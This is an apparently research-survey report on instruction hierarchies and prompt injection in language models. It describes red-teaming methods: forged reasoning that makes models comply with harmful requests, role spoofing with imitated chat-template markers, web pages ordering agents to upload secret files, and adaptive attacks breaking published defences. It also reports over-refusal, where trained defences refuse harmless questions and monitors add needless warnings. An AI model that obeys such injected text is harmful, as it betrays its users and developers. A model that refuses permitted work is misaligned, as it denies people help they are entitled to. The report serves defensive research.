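That test covered one rule and one model, and a developer might be happy for users to get a translation. Kariyappa and Suh therefore ran a broader test with conflicts from *IHEval*, an earlier benchmark, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the conflicting user message. They tested Gemma, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 541 formatting conflicts and 1,860 safety conflicts at each length. The models generally failed more often as the conversation grew, especially on formatting.

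All three models write out their reasoning before they answer, which let the researchers sort the failures into three kinds:

- **Identification.** The reasoning leaves out or misstates the instruction that should win.
- **Conflict resolution.** The reasoning includes the relevant instructions but picks the wrong winner.
- **Realisation.** The reasoning picks the right winner, but the response breaks the rule anyway.

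Qwen mostly failed at conflict resolution in short formatting tests, but increasingly at identification as the conversation grew longer. Claude's safety failures were mainly of the third kind. In one example, the system message contained a secret access code, and the user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that the code had to stay out of the response, but then included it.

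The categories are approximate because written reasoning is an incomplete record of what produced an answer, and because another language model sorted the failures. They are still useful to developers, since training a model to find old instructions would not fix one that finds them but doesn't follow them.

Kariyappa and Suh also had each model check itself. An input monitor runs alongside the main reply and checks the latest message for a conflict. If it finds one, it discards the draft and the model starts again with a warning. An output monitor reads the finished draft and triggers a rewrite if the draft breaks a rule. On formatting conflicts in long conversations, the output monitor cut failures by 81% to 99% in Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, but it increased Gemma's median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor.

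With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the output monitor gave needless warnings on 20.8% of harmless safety requests. When another model revised the attacks up to eight times, the input monitor reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45%. Across the models, it had detected nearly all of the attacks that still succeeded, but its warnings did not change the answers.

### A general rule against an urgent email

Another example from Kariyappa and Suh helps show how a specific request can override a general rule. The system message tells an assistant not to share project details with people outside the company. The user asks the assistant to reply to new emails, one of which is from an outsider asking when the next model will be released. Suppose the outsider also says the matter is urgent because a newspaper goes to print within the hour and needs only the month.

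The assistant should reply to the email without giving the date. The user asked for a reply, so the email is more than material to summarise, but the user can't authorise something the system message forbids.

The rule doesn't mention release dates, so the model must first classify a date as a project detail. The request in the email is explicit and needs no interpretation. The rule is also easier to miss if the system message is long or many exchanges have passed. In the toy model of competing pulls, all of these factors help the attacker.

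The model might notice the rule and still decide that an emergency justifies an exception, even though the rule allows none. Or it might decide to follow the rule but then write that it can't confirm the launch in March, which reveals the date.

A rule that names release dates would make the first mistake less likely, but a developer can't list every detail in advance. The developer could instead let the user approve exceptions. The user could then allow the assistant to share the month, but a claim in the email that the user had already agreed would not count as approval.

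No experiment described here tests this combination of a general rule, a specific request and an urgent tone, so any probability given for the leak would be a guess.

### The type of constraint

Models also have habits of their own, which can help or hurt the system message. To measure them, Geng and colleagues put both formatting rules in the user message without saying which had priority. They calculated

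bias = (R(c1) − R(c2)) / (R(c1) + R(c2))

where R(c1) and R(c2) are how often the model obeyed each rule. A bias of 0 means no preference, and 0.5 means that one rule won three times as often as the other.

Many of the biases were larger than 0.5. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, ten or more sentences to fewer than five, and avoiding keywords to including them. They differed on length, with Qwen preferring short answers and Llama 3.1 8B long ones. An instruction in the system message to use lowercase may therefore seem to have more authority than it does, because the model would probably have used lowercase anyway.

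The models generally followed the priority order better when rules concerned language or letter case than when they required counting. Some of that gap may arise because the models have trouble counting.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) is a much newer test that covers more serious rules. The researchers evaluated 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, running each test five times. They work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. The conflicts cover formatting, permitted topics, accuracy, confidential information, completing the user's task, and which tools the model may use and how.

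The models obeyed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases on average, and the user over tool output in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Models that usually obeyed the system message over the user did not always obey the user over tool output, so a developer building an agent can't rely on the first score to predict the second.

Models also had different weaknesses against users and against tool output. They did worst against users on rules about which tools they could call. Against tool output, they were worse at protecting the content of the answer and the user's task than at protecting secrets or refusing unauthorised actions. For example, several models resisted unauthorised tool use more reliably than instructions to change the language or facts in a response. An email assistant built on such a model might refuse to forward the inbox but still give the user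 a false summary of it.

This may explain why recent models look much safer on tests that count only harmful actions. Kariyappa and Suh also ran AgentDojo, a public test that places fixed injections in tool output to make an agent carry out an attacker's task. The attacks succeeded in 3.69% of cases against Gemma, 0.53% against GPT-5.3 and none against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such a test would count a changed fact in a summary as a success only if the attacker's task was to change it.

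Given the 2026 scores, the percentages in *Control Illusion* are a poor guide to current models. The two benchmarks contain different conflicts, so the rise from under 50% to 84.6% isn't an exact measure of progress. But the claim that separating system and user messages fails to create a usable hierarchy now fits only the weaker models. The newer results support the narrower claim that models follow the hierarchy unevenly, and less reliably when the conflicting instruction is in tool output.

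### More sources and more levels

*IHEval (2025)* has nine tasks in which instructions from system messages, user messages, earlier conversation and tool output either agree or conflict, and programs check every answer. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports overall scores under conflict of 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 42.8% for Qwen2.5 32B. A low score doesn't always mean that a model followed the wrong source. Llama 3.1 8B could barely do the two tool tasks, scoring 7.9% and 0% even when the instructions agreed.

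Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, used more realistic system messages, 14 of them based on prompts that people had published in OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's chat service. They wrote 239 test cases by hand, some compatible with the system message and some not. Another 504 cases try to distract the model from its instructions by showing it examples of unrelated tasks. These cases don't tell the model to disobey the system message, so they test whether it abandons its role when the conversation changes subject.

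A training recipe that works on one model needs to be tested again on others, since training on the same project's data affected two small models very differently. Supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on *IHEval*'s safety conflicts from 15.2% to 85.5%. For Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning alone raised the score from 11.0% to 61.2%, but adding preference optimisation lowered it to 20.7%.

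Real agents may have many more than four levels. A coding agent can receive rules from a company, a project, a folder, a plug-in and a user, and a group chat can include administrators and guests who all write under the user role. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 levels by numbering the priority of each instruction within a single message and telling the model in the prompt that lower numbers take precedence. The instructions contradicted each other openly, and none were designed to trick the model.

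The best models passed fewer than half of the 853 tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed about 40%. Accuracy fell as the number of levels increased. Changing only how the priorities were written in the prompt, and not their order, lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

A model can score 40% while obeying most of the winning instructions, because breaking any one of them fails the whole task. Each coding task has about six, so a model that obeyed each one independently with probability 0.86 would pass 0.86^6, or about 40%, of the tasks. A 14% error rate per instruction is still high for an agent that has to follow many rules at once. The result doesn't measure role-weighting directly, since all the conflicts are inside one message, but it does suggest that training on a few fixed roles has not taught models to apply an arbitrary ranking.

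### Changing the balance while the model runs

The method in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, called V-Steer, gives the system message more influence without retraining the model. It works on attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from earlier tokens. A head's output is

o = Σ α(t) × v(t)

where v(t) is a list of numbers representing the token at position t, and α(t) is how much weight the head gives to that token. V-Steer multiplies v(t) by 3.5 for tokens in the system message's instruction and by 0.25 for tokens in the conflicting one. In the heads it changes, the system message's instruction gains a factor of 14 over its competitor.

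It changes only the attention heads where the lower-ranked instruction contributes more to the first word of the reply. The researchers found almost the same heads when the system message stressed that its rule was compulsory. This may be why emphasis helped so little in *Control Illusion*.

On that benchmark's simple conflicts, V-Steer raised the system message's share of wins from 6.8% to 83.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 14.2% to 83.2% for the 70B version. The gains on *IHEval* were smaller, from 11.4% to 38.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 42.8% to 63.8% for Qwen2.5 32B. The method also works on social cues. Using it to weaken the higher-status rule reduced that rule's share of wins to between 8% and 23%.

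V-Steer requires labels for the words that form the conflicting instruction, and an attacker won't provide them. A simpler version boosts the whole system message and weakens the whole user message. It did nearly as well on most of the simple conflicts, but on *IHEval* it raised Qwen2.5 32B only to 46.6%. It also weakens the question the model must answer, and Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.1% to 57.6%. With a milder setting, the MMLU score fell only to 64.2%, and the model still followed the system message in 60.6% of the simple conflicts.

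## How does a model decide whose text it is reading?

Ranking the roles helps only if the model attributes each piece of text to the right role. Suppose the email assistant treats Bob's order to forward the inbox as a message from the user. The instruction hierarchy then requires it to forward the inbox, and the better it has learned the hierarchy, the more reliably it will do so. Researchers use the term "role confusion" for cases where the model internally treats text as coming from a role other than the one on its label.

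A formula helps to separate the two ways an injection can succeed. Let q be the chance that the model mistakes an injected request for the user's. Let c be the rate at which it carries out that request for a real user, and d the rate at which it follows the request despite placing it correctly in tool output. The attack success rate is then

q × c + (1 − q) × d

Training on a ranking of roles mainly lowers d, but a low d is not enough. If q is 90% and c is 50%, the attack still succeeds 45% of the time even when d is zero. This calculation is only an approximation, because attribution in a real model is probably a matter of degree.

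### Shortcuts in role training

A model could pass most tests of role-weighting by recognising attacks instead of roles, because the hostile text in those tests always has the lower role. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these abilities by putting the same sentence in either role. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data that followed Wallace and colleagues' method. Each test prompt had a system message with a rule about what to refuse, a user request that broke the rule, and a sentence telling the model to ignore its restrictions.

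When that sentence was in the user message, the fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time. When it was in the system message, so that the developer had apparently lifted the rule, the model still refused 99.2% of the time. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% and 74% of the time in the same two cases, so fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to role. That should not have happened if the model had learned to use the role label, although a system message that contradicts itself is an odd test and refusing is a defensible response to it.

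Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each one, the system message set a task, and the user's text could be read either as material for that task or as a separate instruction. The correct response always treated it as material. They tested the model with hostile messages to a password checker. Since the training contained no attacks, the model could not succeed by remembering them.

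The trained model resisted 86% to 90% of the attacks in two tests but only 33% in the other two. In one failure, a user asked the model to check the grammar of a phrase that was also the checker's approval message, and the model output the approval while checking the grammar. Similar tasks had always been in the system message during training, and the model had apparently learned to obey them wherever they appeared. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the responses hardly changed. After they added swapped examples to the training, resistance in the two tests with low resistance rose from 33% to 96% and 72%.

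The improved model had a second shortcut, which was to treat the text nearest the start of the input as privileged and everything after it as roughly equal. System messages usually come first, so this rule works on most training data. In one test, adding a few general sentences before the main instruction in the system message cut the model's success from 100% to below 50%, while adding them afterwards did less damage. Inserting blank tokens had a similar effect, as did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position.

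*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) found similar shortcuts in StruQ and SecAlign, the two methods that train a model to ignore instructions in the data part of a prompt. Li, Yu and colleagues put two harmless questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, into one prompt and counted refusals.

| Model and training | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
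| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

These models are supposed to ignore instructions in the data part, so ignoring a question there can be correct. But a model that relied on the label would treat two questions in the same part alike. Li and colleagues also found that adding a single word common in attacks raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, and that accuracy on topics missing from the training data fell by up to 40%.

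The position shortcut inconveniences users and also helps attackers. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 13B on examples like StruQ's, which place the hostile text at the end of a document. The model resisted 99% of plain injections at the end, but only 68% when the attacker put text at both the beginning and the end.

### Role probes

A model's responses alone do not show whether it misattributed a request or attributed it correctly and obeyed anyway. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, therefore used role probes to measure attribution inside the model. A role probe is a small classifier that estimates a token's role from its activations, the list of numbers that represents the token at each layer.

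To train the probes, the researchers took passages of ordinary web text and put each passage under five different labels: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning. (Chat templates for models that write out their reasoning give it a label of its own.) Because the passage is the same every time, only the label can account for a consistent difference in the activations. If h is a token's activations, the probe gives each role k a score

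s(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(k) = e^(s(k)) / Σ e^(s(j))

where the sum runs over all five roles, and training sets the numbers w(k) and b(k). The classifier is linear, so it can detect a role only if the model already represents it along a fixed direction in the activations.

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning got an average reasoning probability of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's. The figure for the reasoning was still 83% when the researchers removed all the labels, and 85% when they put the whole conversation under the user label. In the latter case, the probability that the reasoning came from a user was only 2%.

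The same thing happens when text that reads like a user's message appears under the tool label, as it can in indirect injection. In four open models, the researchers put users' messages from 200 real conversations under that label. The average user probability was between 76% and 88%, and the tool probability never exceeded 20%. Style and label evidently shift the activations in the same directions, with style having the larger effect.

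A probe only measures the directions it was fitted to, and the true label may be recoverable from others, so Ye and colleagues go too far in concluding that the role boundary does not exist in the model's internal representations. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained a different probe to tell instruction tokens from data tokens, using prompts chosen to rule out easy clues such as vocabulary. In ordinary fine-tuned models, the probe became reliable after several layers, so the information was present, though the models did not necessarily use it well.

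### Role confusion and attack success

Ye and colleagues next tested whether role confusion leads to successful attacks. They wrote text in the style of a model's own reasoning, arguing that a harmful request was acceptable, and added it to the user's message. (This report calls that a jailbreak, since the user asks for forbidden content.) Without the forged reasoning, six OpenAI models complied with 4% or fewer of the requests. With it, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three with more than 80%.

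The quality of the argument in the forged reasoning barely mattered. Absurd reasons worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Style mattered much more. When another model reworded the forged reasoning but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%, and the average reasoning probability fell from 79% to 29%. Rewording can change more than style, so the experiment doesn't isolate style perfectly, but the success of absurd reasons makes it unlikely that the reworded versions failed because they were less persuasive.

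Forged reasoning also worked through tool output. The researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page in which they had planted an order to upload a secret file. The order alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts against most of the models, and in 26% against gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

The largest test used ordinary injections without forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues put one fixed command inside 212 different wrappers, some of which contained a claim that the command came from the user. They measured the average user probability of the command, excluding the wrapper, and sorted 1,000 attacks into groups by the result. The success rate was 2% in the group with the lowest user probability and 70% in the group with the highest. Success also rose with user probability among attacks whose wrappers all contained the claim, so the claim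 alone doesn't explain the relationship.

This is a correlation, and a wrapper could affect both the probe's measurement and the agent's obedience without one causing the other. The model's response can't have influenced the measurement, though, because the probe takes it before the model generates anything. The probes also covered only four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

The same method supports the earlier finding about position. The system probability fell steadily with a token's distance from the start of the input, and adding system markers made no difference. Wang and colleagues had earlier reached much the same conclusion from other models' responses.

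### Requests that pose as the user's

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues published tests of role spoofing on six frontier models. In role spoofing, an attacker writes text that passes for a message from the user. The injections were worded like a user's request and imitated the structure of the chat template with typed characters that resemble its markers. The tokenizer encoded these characters as ordinary text, so every real special token stayed in its proper place.

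The tests used office tasks from AgentDojo. For each model, the researchers drew more than 100 random pairs, each with one user task and one attacker task. The ratio corrects the attack's success rate for tasks that the model refuses even when the user requests them.

| Model | Request in tool output | Request from the user | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
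| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

Opus 5's ratio exceeds 100% by less than the margin of error. In the formula, the ratio equals q if d is zero, which would mean GPT-5.4 mistook the injected request for the user's about 96% of the time. If d is above zero, q is somewhat lower.

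These figures come from tests that favored the attacker, who could insert any characters into the tool output without the application altering them. AgentDojo normally converts tool output to YAML, a text format that escapes some characters, rewriting them so that they can't serve as formatting. Edelman and colleagues repeated the test with this conversion and got a ratio of 86.6% for GPT-5.4, but the attack on Opus 5 failed. When the application used JSON instead and escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping stopped the attack in only one of the four cases, so it isn't a reliable defense.

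Some AgentDojo attacks are suspicious no matter who makes the request, so Edelman and colleagues also built a set of 24 tasks in which any task could be the user's or the attacker's. Five of the six models tested followed the injected task at least 98.5% of the time, and the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 72.5% of the time.

By contrast, Kariyappa and Suh's fixed AgentDojo injections almost never succeeded against GPT-5.3 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models and set-ups differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. But we would expect this difference if recent models had learned to recognise familiar injections without becoming much better at tracking roles.

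Edelman and colleagues tested which cues mislead each model by showing it a conversation and asking whether a certain snippet came from a tool. In one version, a single message contained text that read like other people's messages, without imitated markers. In the other, the messages contained imitated markers and random web text, so the content gave no clue. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely misled by content and often misled by imitated markers, whereas GPT-5.4 was misled by content more often. The results depended on the wording of the question, so the exact rates mean little. Still, they suggest that style does not dominate in every model as it did in the four that Ye and colleagues studied.

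### Training against imitated content

A model can work out the role of a message in at least three ways. It can judge by the message's style and subject. It can use the role name after the latest message marker, whether real or imitated. Or it can use the role name after the latest real special token, which is the only method that an attacker can't fool.

| Method | Ordinary conversation | Imitated content | Imitated markers | Both |
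| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Any marker, real or imitated | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Real markers only | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

All three methods work on ordinary conversations, so ordinary training does not favour the third. Training against imitated content penalises the first method but not the second. A model that uses the second method can therefore score perfectly in this training and still be vulnerable to imitated markers.

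Edelman and colleagues make this precise with a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand. The network looks for the role name with the highest score, and one part of the score is

β × (n + s(real) + η × s(fake))

Here n is 1 for the role names "user" and "tool" and 0 for other tokens. The terms s(real) and s(fake) measure how closely a token follows a real or an imitated marker, and β is a positive constant. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much imitated markers count. If no training example contains an imitated marker, s(fake) is always zero during training, so η has no effect on the network's outputs or the training loss. Training therefore cannot push η towards the safe value of zero, however long it lasts.

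They also trained small networks on artificial conversations made of random tokens. Early training used text that mostly had no markers, with some markers made of ordinary characters, as in web text. Later training used special tokens as markers. After this, the networks identified the source of text by its content, so imitated content fooled them but imitated markers did not. After further training against imitated content, they resisted it but became vulnerable to imitated markers, and attacks combining the two still worked.

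The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, one against each kind of imitation. The table shows how often each version correctly identified a snippet's source when tested on imitations not used in training.

| Test | Before | Trained on imitated content | Trained on imitated markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitated content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
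| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy handled new examples of the attack it was trained on but learned little or nothing about the other attack. OpenAI found that training on simple conflicts generalised to injections in tool output, but the results from these copies show that training doesn't always generalise in the way a developer needs.

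A developer could train on both kinds, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist every attack in their paper. But they doubt that such training would produce a model that relies only on real markers. Wang and colleagues removed one shortcut and found another, which supports that doubt.

### Shifted position numbers

In an ordinary chat template, only a few tokens at the start of a message indicate its role, while its style is present throughout. Wang and colleagues suspect that models take shortcuts because the role label is such a weak signal. Wu and colleagues add that the signal may weaken over a long document. Several fixes therefore mark every token with its role. The application supplies the mark, so nothing in an email can change it, but the application must label the text correctly.

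The simplest fix changes the position numbers that a model already receives. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. Wang and colleagues give it position k + 1 + d instead, leaving a gap of d between the roles and keeping the normal order within each. They then fine-tune the model with this gap. The best gap was 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma.

The table shows the share of attacks that each model resisted. Gandalf, like TensorTrust, is an online game in which players attack a model.

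| Test | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, with gap | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma, with gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gandalf, summarising | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap barely lowered accuracy on ordinary password checks, where Llama scored 96% to 97% instead of 98%. It also made both models rely less on how close text was to the start of the input. But for Llama, adding swapped examples without a gap did at least as well on all four tests, and much better on the two from TensorTrust. Wang and colleagues prefer the gap because swapped examples remove only a shortcut that somebody has already found. That is reasonable, but the two methods work together in their results, so a developer has no reason to choose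 between them.

### Role embeddings

A model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is the same wherever the token appears. Instructional Segment Embedding, or ISE, adds a second list that depends on the role:

input = E(token) + S(role)

Wu and colleagues used four roles (system, user, data and the model's own output), so the method adds only four lists of numbers to the model. Ordinary fine-tuning sets their values.

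With harmless training data, ISE raised Llama 2 13B's average resistance to four kinds of indirect injection from 50.6% to 66.4%. The hardest kind imitates a reply to the real task and then gives a new instruction. The model resisted 7% of these attacks without ISE and 40% with it. When the training data contained attacks, resistance to familiar injections was about 99% with or without ISE, but ISE raised resistance to injections in new places from 83% to 90%. In a broader test on Llama 3 8B, modelled on the work of Wallace and colleagues, the average gain was up to 18.7 percentage points.

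Across 17 kinds of injection, ISE with special tokens raised average resistance after harmless training from 25% to 51%, but it had no effect with delimiters made of ordinary text. Against a program that repeatedly revised its injections, resistance rose from 40% to 57% in one version of the model and from 65% to 70% in the version with the most relevant training. Against adaptive jailbreaks, the models gave safe responses at most 4% of the time with or without ISE. This is expected, because a jailbreak can succeed even when the model correctly identifies the source of the request.

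### Rotated embeddings

ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data and leaves those of instructions unchanged. It splits each data embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Rotation preserves the distances and angles between embeddings, so the embeddings of two words with similar meanings stay equally close when both words are data. The rotation is fixed and adds no learned parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning so that its later layers can work with the rotated embeddings.

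Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples, none of which contained attacks. They first measured how well each model followed an unrelated instruction when it appeared in the instruction part and ignored it when it appeared in the data part. Scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for models that had special tokens and a prompt explaining which part was which. The next table shows average success rates for indirect injections across the six models.

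| Test | Ordinary embeddings | ASIDE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ's attacks, standard placement | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ's attacks, new placement | 45% | 36% |

With ASIDE, direct injections succeeded about nine percentage points less often in two tests and about as often as without it in two others. Results varied by model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate on one of the direct tests was 78% with ASIDE and 66% without it.

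In another experiment, Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words in the data part the unrotated embeddings of instructions and changed nothing else. The injections succeeded almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the model uses the mark, and a cleaner causal test than any correlation between a probe's output and attack success.

Zverev and colleagues also retested ISE and found almost no average benefit against indirect injection. Wu and colleagues had reported that ISE raised Llama 2 13B's resistance to StruQ's attacks by 16 percentage points after harmless training. Zverev and colleagues tested the same model on StruQ's attacks, also after harmless training, and saw attack success fall only from 45.3% to 44.2%. Differences in prompts and training settings may explain this, and Zverev and colleagues were comparing ISE with a method of their own, but the retest still gives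 developers reason to treat the original gain with caution.

The probes suggest a reason for the difference between the methods. With either one, a linear classifier can tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer. In later layers, its accuracy stays higher with ASIDE than with ISE, where it drops to about the level of an ordinary model.

### Separate streams

A more thorough change would stop joining all the messages into one sequence. Edelman and colleagues mention a design from *Multi-stream LLMs* (Su and colleagues, 2026) that splits the roles into separate streams, so that training directly teaches the model which tokens belong to which role. They list it among the designs with reported gains against prompt injection but give no figure. Information must still pass between the streams, because the assistant can't summarise Bob's email unless the email affects its reply.

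### Probes as detectors

Edelman and colleagues propose leaving the model unchanged and using role confusion as a warning sign. The application always has a record of each message's true role. If it can also read the role that the model has assigned internally, it can flag any tool output that the model is treating as a user message.

The first method tested was to ask the model who had sent a passage. In 1,000 conversations each with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, this caught every spoofed message and raised no false alarms. But when the injected text also told the model how to answer such a question, the detection rate fell to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen. Asking also takes a lot of extra computation.

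A linear probe caught all of the same attacks, including those the questioning missed. Unlike the probes of Ye and colleagues, it was trained on whole conversations, and training worked best when these were filled with random tokens. Random text has no style, so only the conversation's structure reveals the roles. The probe scores every token in a tool message, and the application uses only the highest score, so an attacker can't lower it by surrounding the injection with harmless text.

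On new tasks and attacks, the probes caught more than 99% of successful role-spoofing injections with no false alarms, outperforming classifiers trained directly on examples of injections. The clean tests contained 2,156 conversations, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 700 at the 95% confidence level. That rate would be tolerable if the application only showed a warning, but annoying if it blocked the message each time.

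The probes can detect only role spoofing, so they miss cases where the model correctly attributes an order to a web page and follows it anyway. Edelman and colleagues also report no attack designed to keep the probe's score low while still fooling the model. An attacker with access to an open-weight model could try to find one, and until researchers have tried, the 99% is only a result from a fixed test.

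### Do any of these repairs make a boundary?

The marks themselves meet the definition of an enforced boundary because the application sets them, whether as a gap, a role embedding or a rotation, and no wording in an email can change them. Special tokens already protect the edges of a message in this way, and these methods extend the protection to every token inside.

How the later layers use the mark is still a learned preference. In ASIDE, Zverev and colleagues identified a direction in the activations that indicates an instruction. The share of injected tokens that activated it fell from 39% to 15%, but more than a quarter of StruQ's standard attacks still succeeded.

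The papers on role embeddings, shifted positions and separate streams also leave out the most relevant test. As Edelman and colleagues point out, they did not test injections with forged special tokens, the attack that worked so well on frontier models. Wu and colleagues did test similar attacks, including typed imitations of the prompt's delimiters. After training on harmless data, ISE raised resistance to these attacks from 6–10% to 27–51%, so about half or more still succeeded. Training on such attacks brought resistance to nearly 100% with or without ISE.

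A probe is not a security boundary either. The application compares the probe's score with its own record of the true role. An attacker can't change that record, but the score comes from activations that the attacker's text helps to produce.

Edelman and colleagues prove that a network can track roles perfectly under some conditions. With η at zero, their hand-built network identifies the true role in every conversation up to a chosen length, whatever the attacker writes between the real markers. It does this even though it processes trusted and untrusted text together and gives a word the same embedding in both, so the overlap between internal states that Pant and colleagues assume is avoidable, at least for this narrow task. But the proof covers a small network with known weights, and nobody has shown that training produces such a mechanism in a large model or found a way to verify that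 it has.

Perfect attribution would reduce q in the formula to zero, but it would not change d, the rate at which the model follows requests that it has correctly attributed to tool output. For example, a model can correctly attribute an email to Bob and still do what he asks.

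## How often do trained models fail when attackers adapt?

Many of the low attack success rates reported so far come from attacks that researchers wrote in advance. When attackers can see how a defended model responds and revise their text, they often succeed on more than 90% of tasks, even against defences that had looked almost perfect. The main evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which reports attacks on 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. Most of its authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which sell the kind of model under attack. Newer commercial models do much better on tests published by their developers and outside companies, but few of those tests let the attacker adapt.

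### Four kinds of attacker

Three of the 12 defences change the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three train the model, four add a separate classifier to detect attacks, and two rely on a check whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

Nasr and colleagues used the same loop in every attack and ran it in four ways. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each one came to working, and uses the most promising to write the next batch.

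A gradient attack uses the model's internal numbers to estimate which token changes would make the desired output more probable. The standard version makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, 256,000 in total, to produce a 20-token string. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable on language models and used one against a single defence.

In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacker model with no safety training gets five tries per session and receives the target's response and a score after each try. It has 32 sessions per example, or 160 tries, and training then makes its more successful strategies more likely.

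In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of earlier attempts and writes eight new ones at a time, with no change to its weights. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10. These ratings can guide the search before any attempt succeeds, which a plain pass or fail could not do. The limit was 800 queries per case.

The fourth attacker was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. They watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text, and they beat all 40 challenges.

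Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on attackers' computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computing it takes to break it. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours isn't secure in the way a cipher is.

### Results for trained defences

Meta SecAlign, which trains a model on pairs of good and bad responses to injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded in 96% of cases. The reinforcement learning attacker got StruQ's model to output a chosen phrase in every case tried. Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks and does not rank roles, also failed 100% of the time. The reinforcement learning attacker usually succeeded by writing text that imitated a system message, which fits the evidence on role confusion.

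The table shows results on 80 AgentDojo cases for four models without added defences. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template. The search figure is the share of cases in which at least one of up to 800 attempts worked, and the median excludes cases where every attempt failed.

| Model | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
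| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Meta SecAlign 70B is Llama 3.3 70B with extra training, so comparing the two shows what that training achieved. It stopped most of the fixed attacks that had succeeded. Against search attacks, it raised the median number of queries needed from 14 to 37 but prevented success in only 4% of cases. An attacker would notice the increase, but a program can easily send 37 queries.

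GPT-5 Mini, the model that OpenAI later trained on IH-Challenge, resisted the attacks best. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would have produced a high success rate against it too, but that isn't obviously right, because most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

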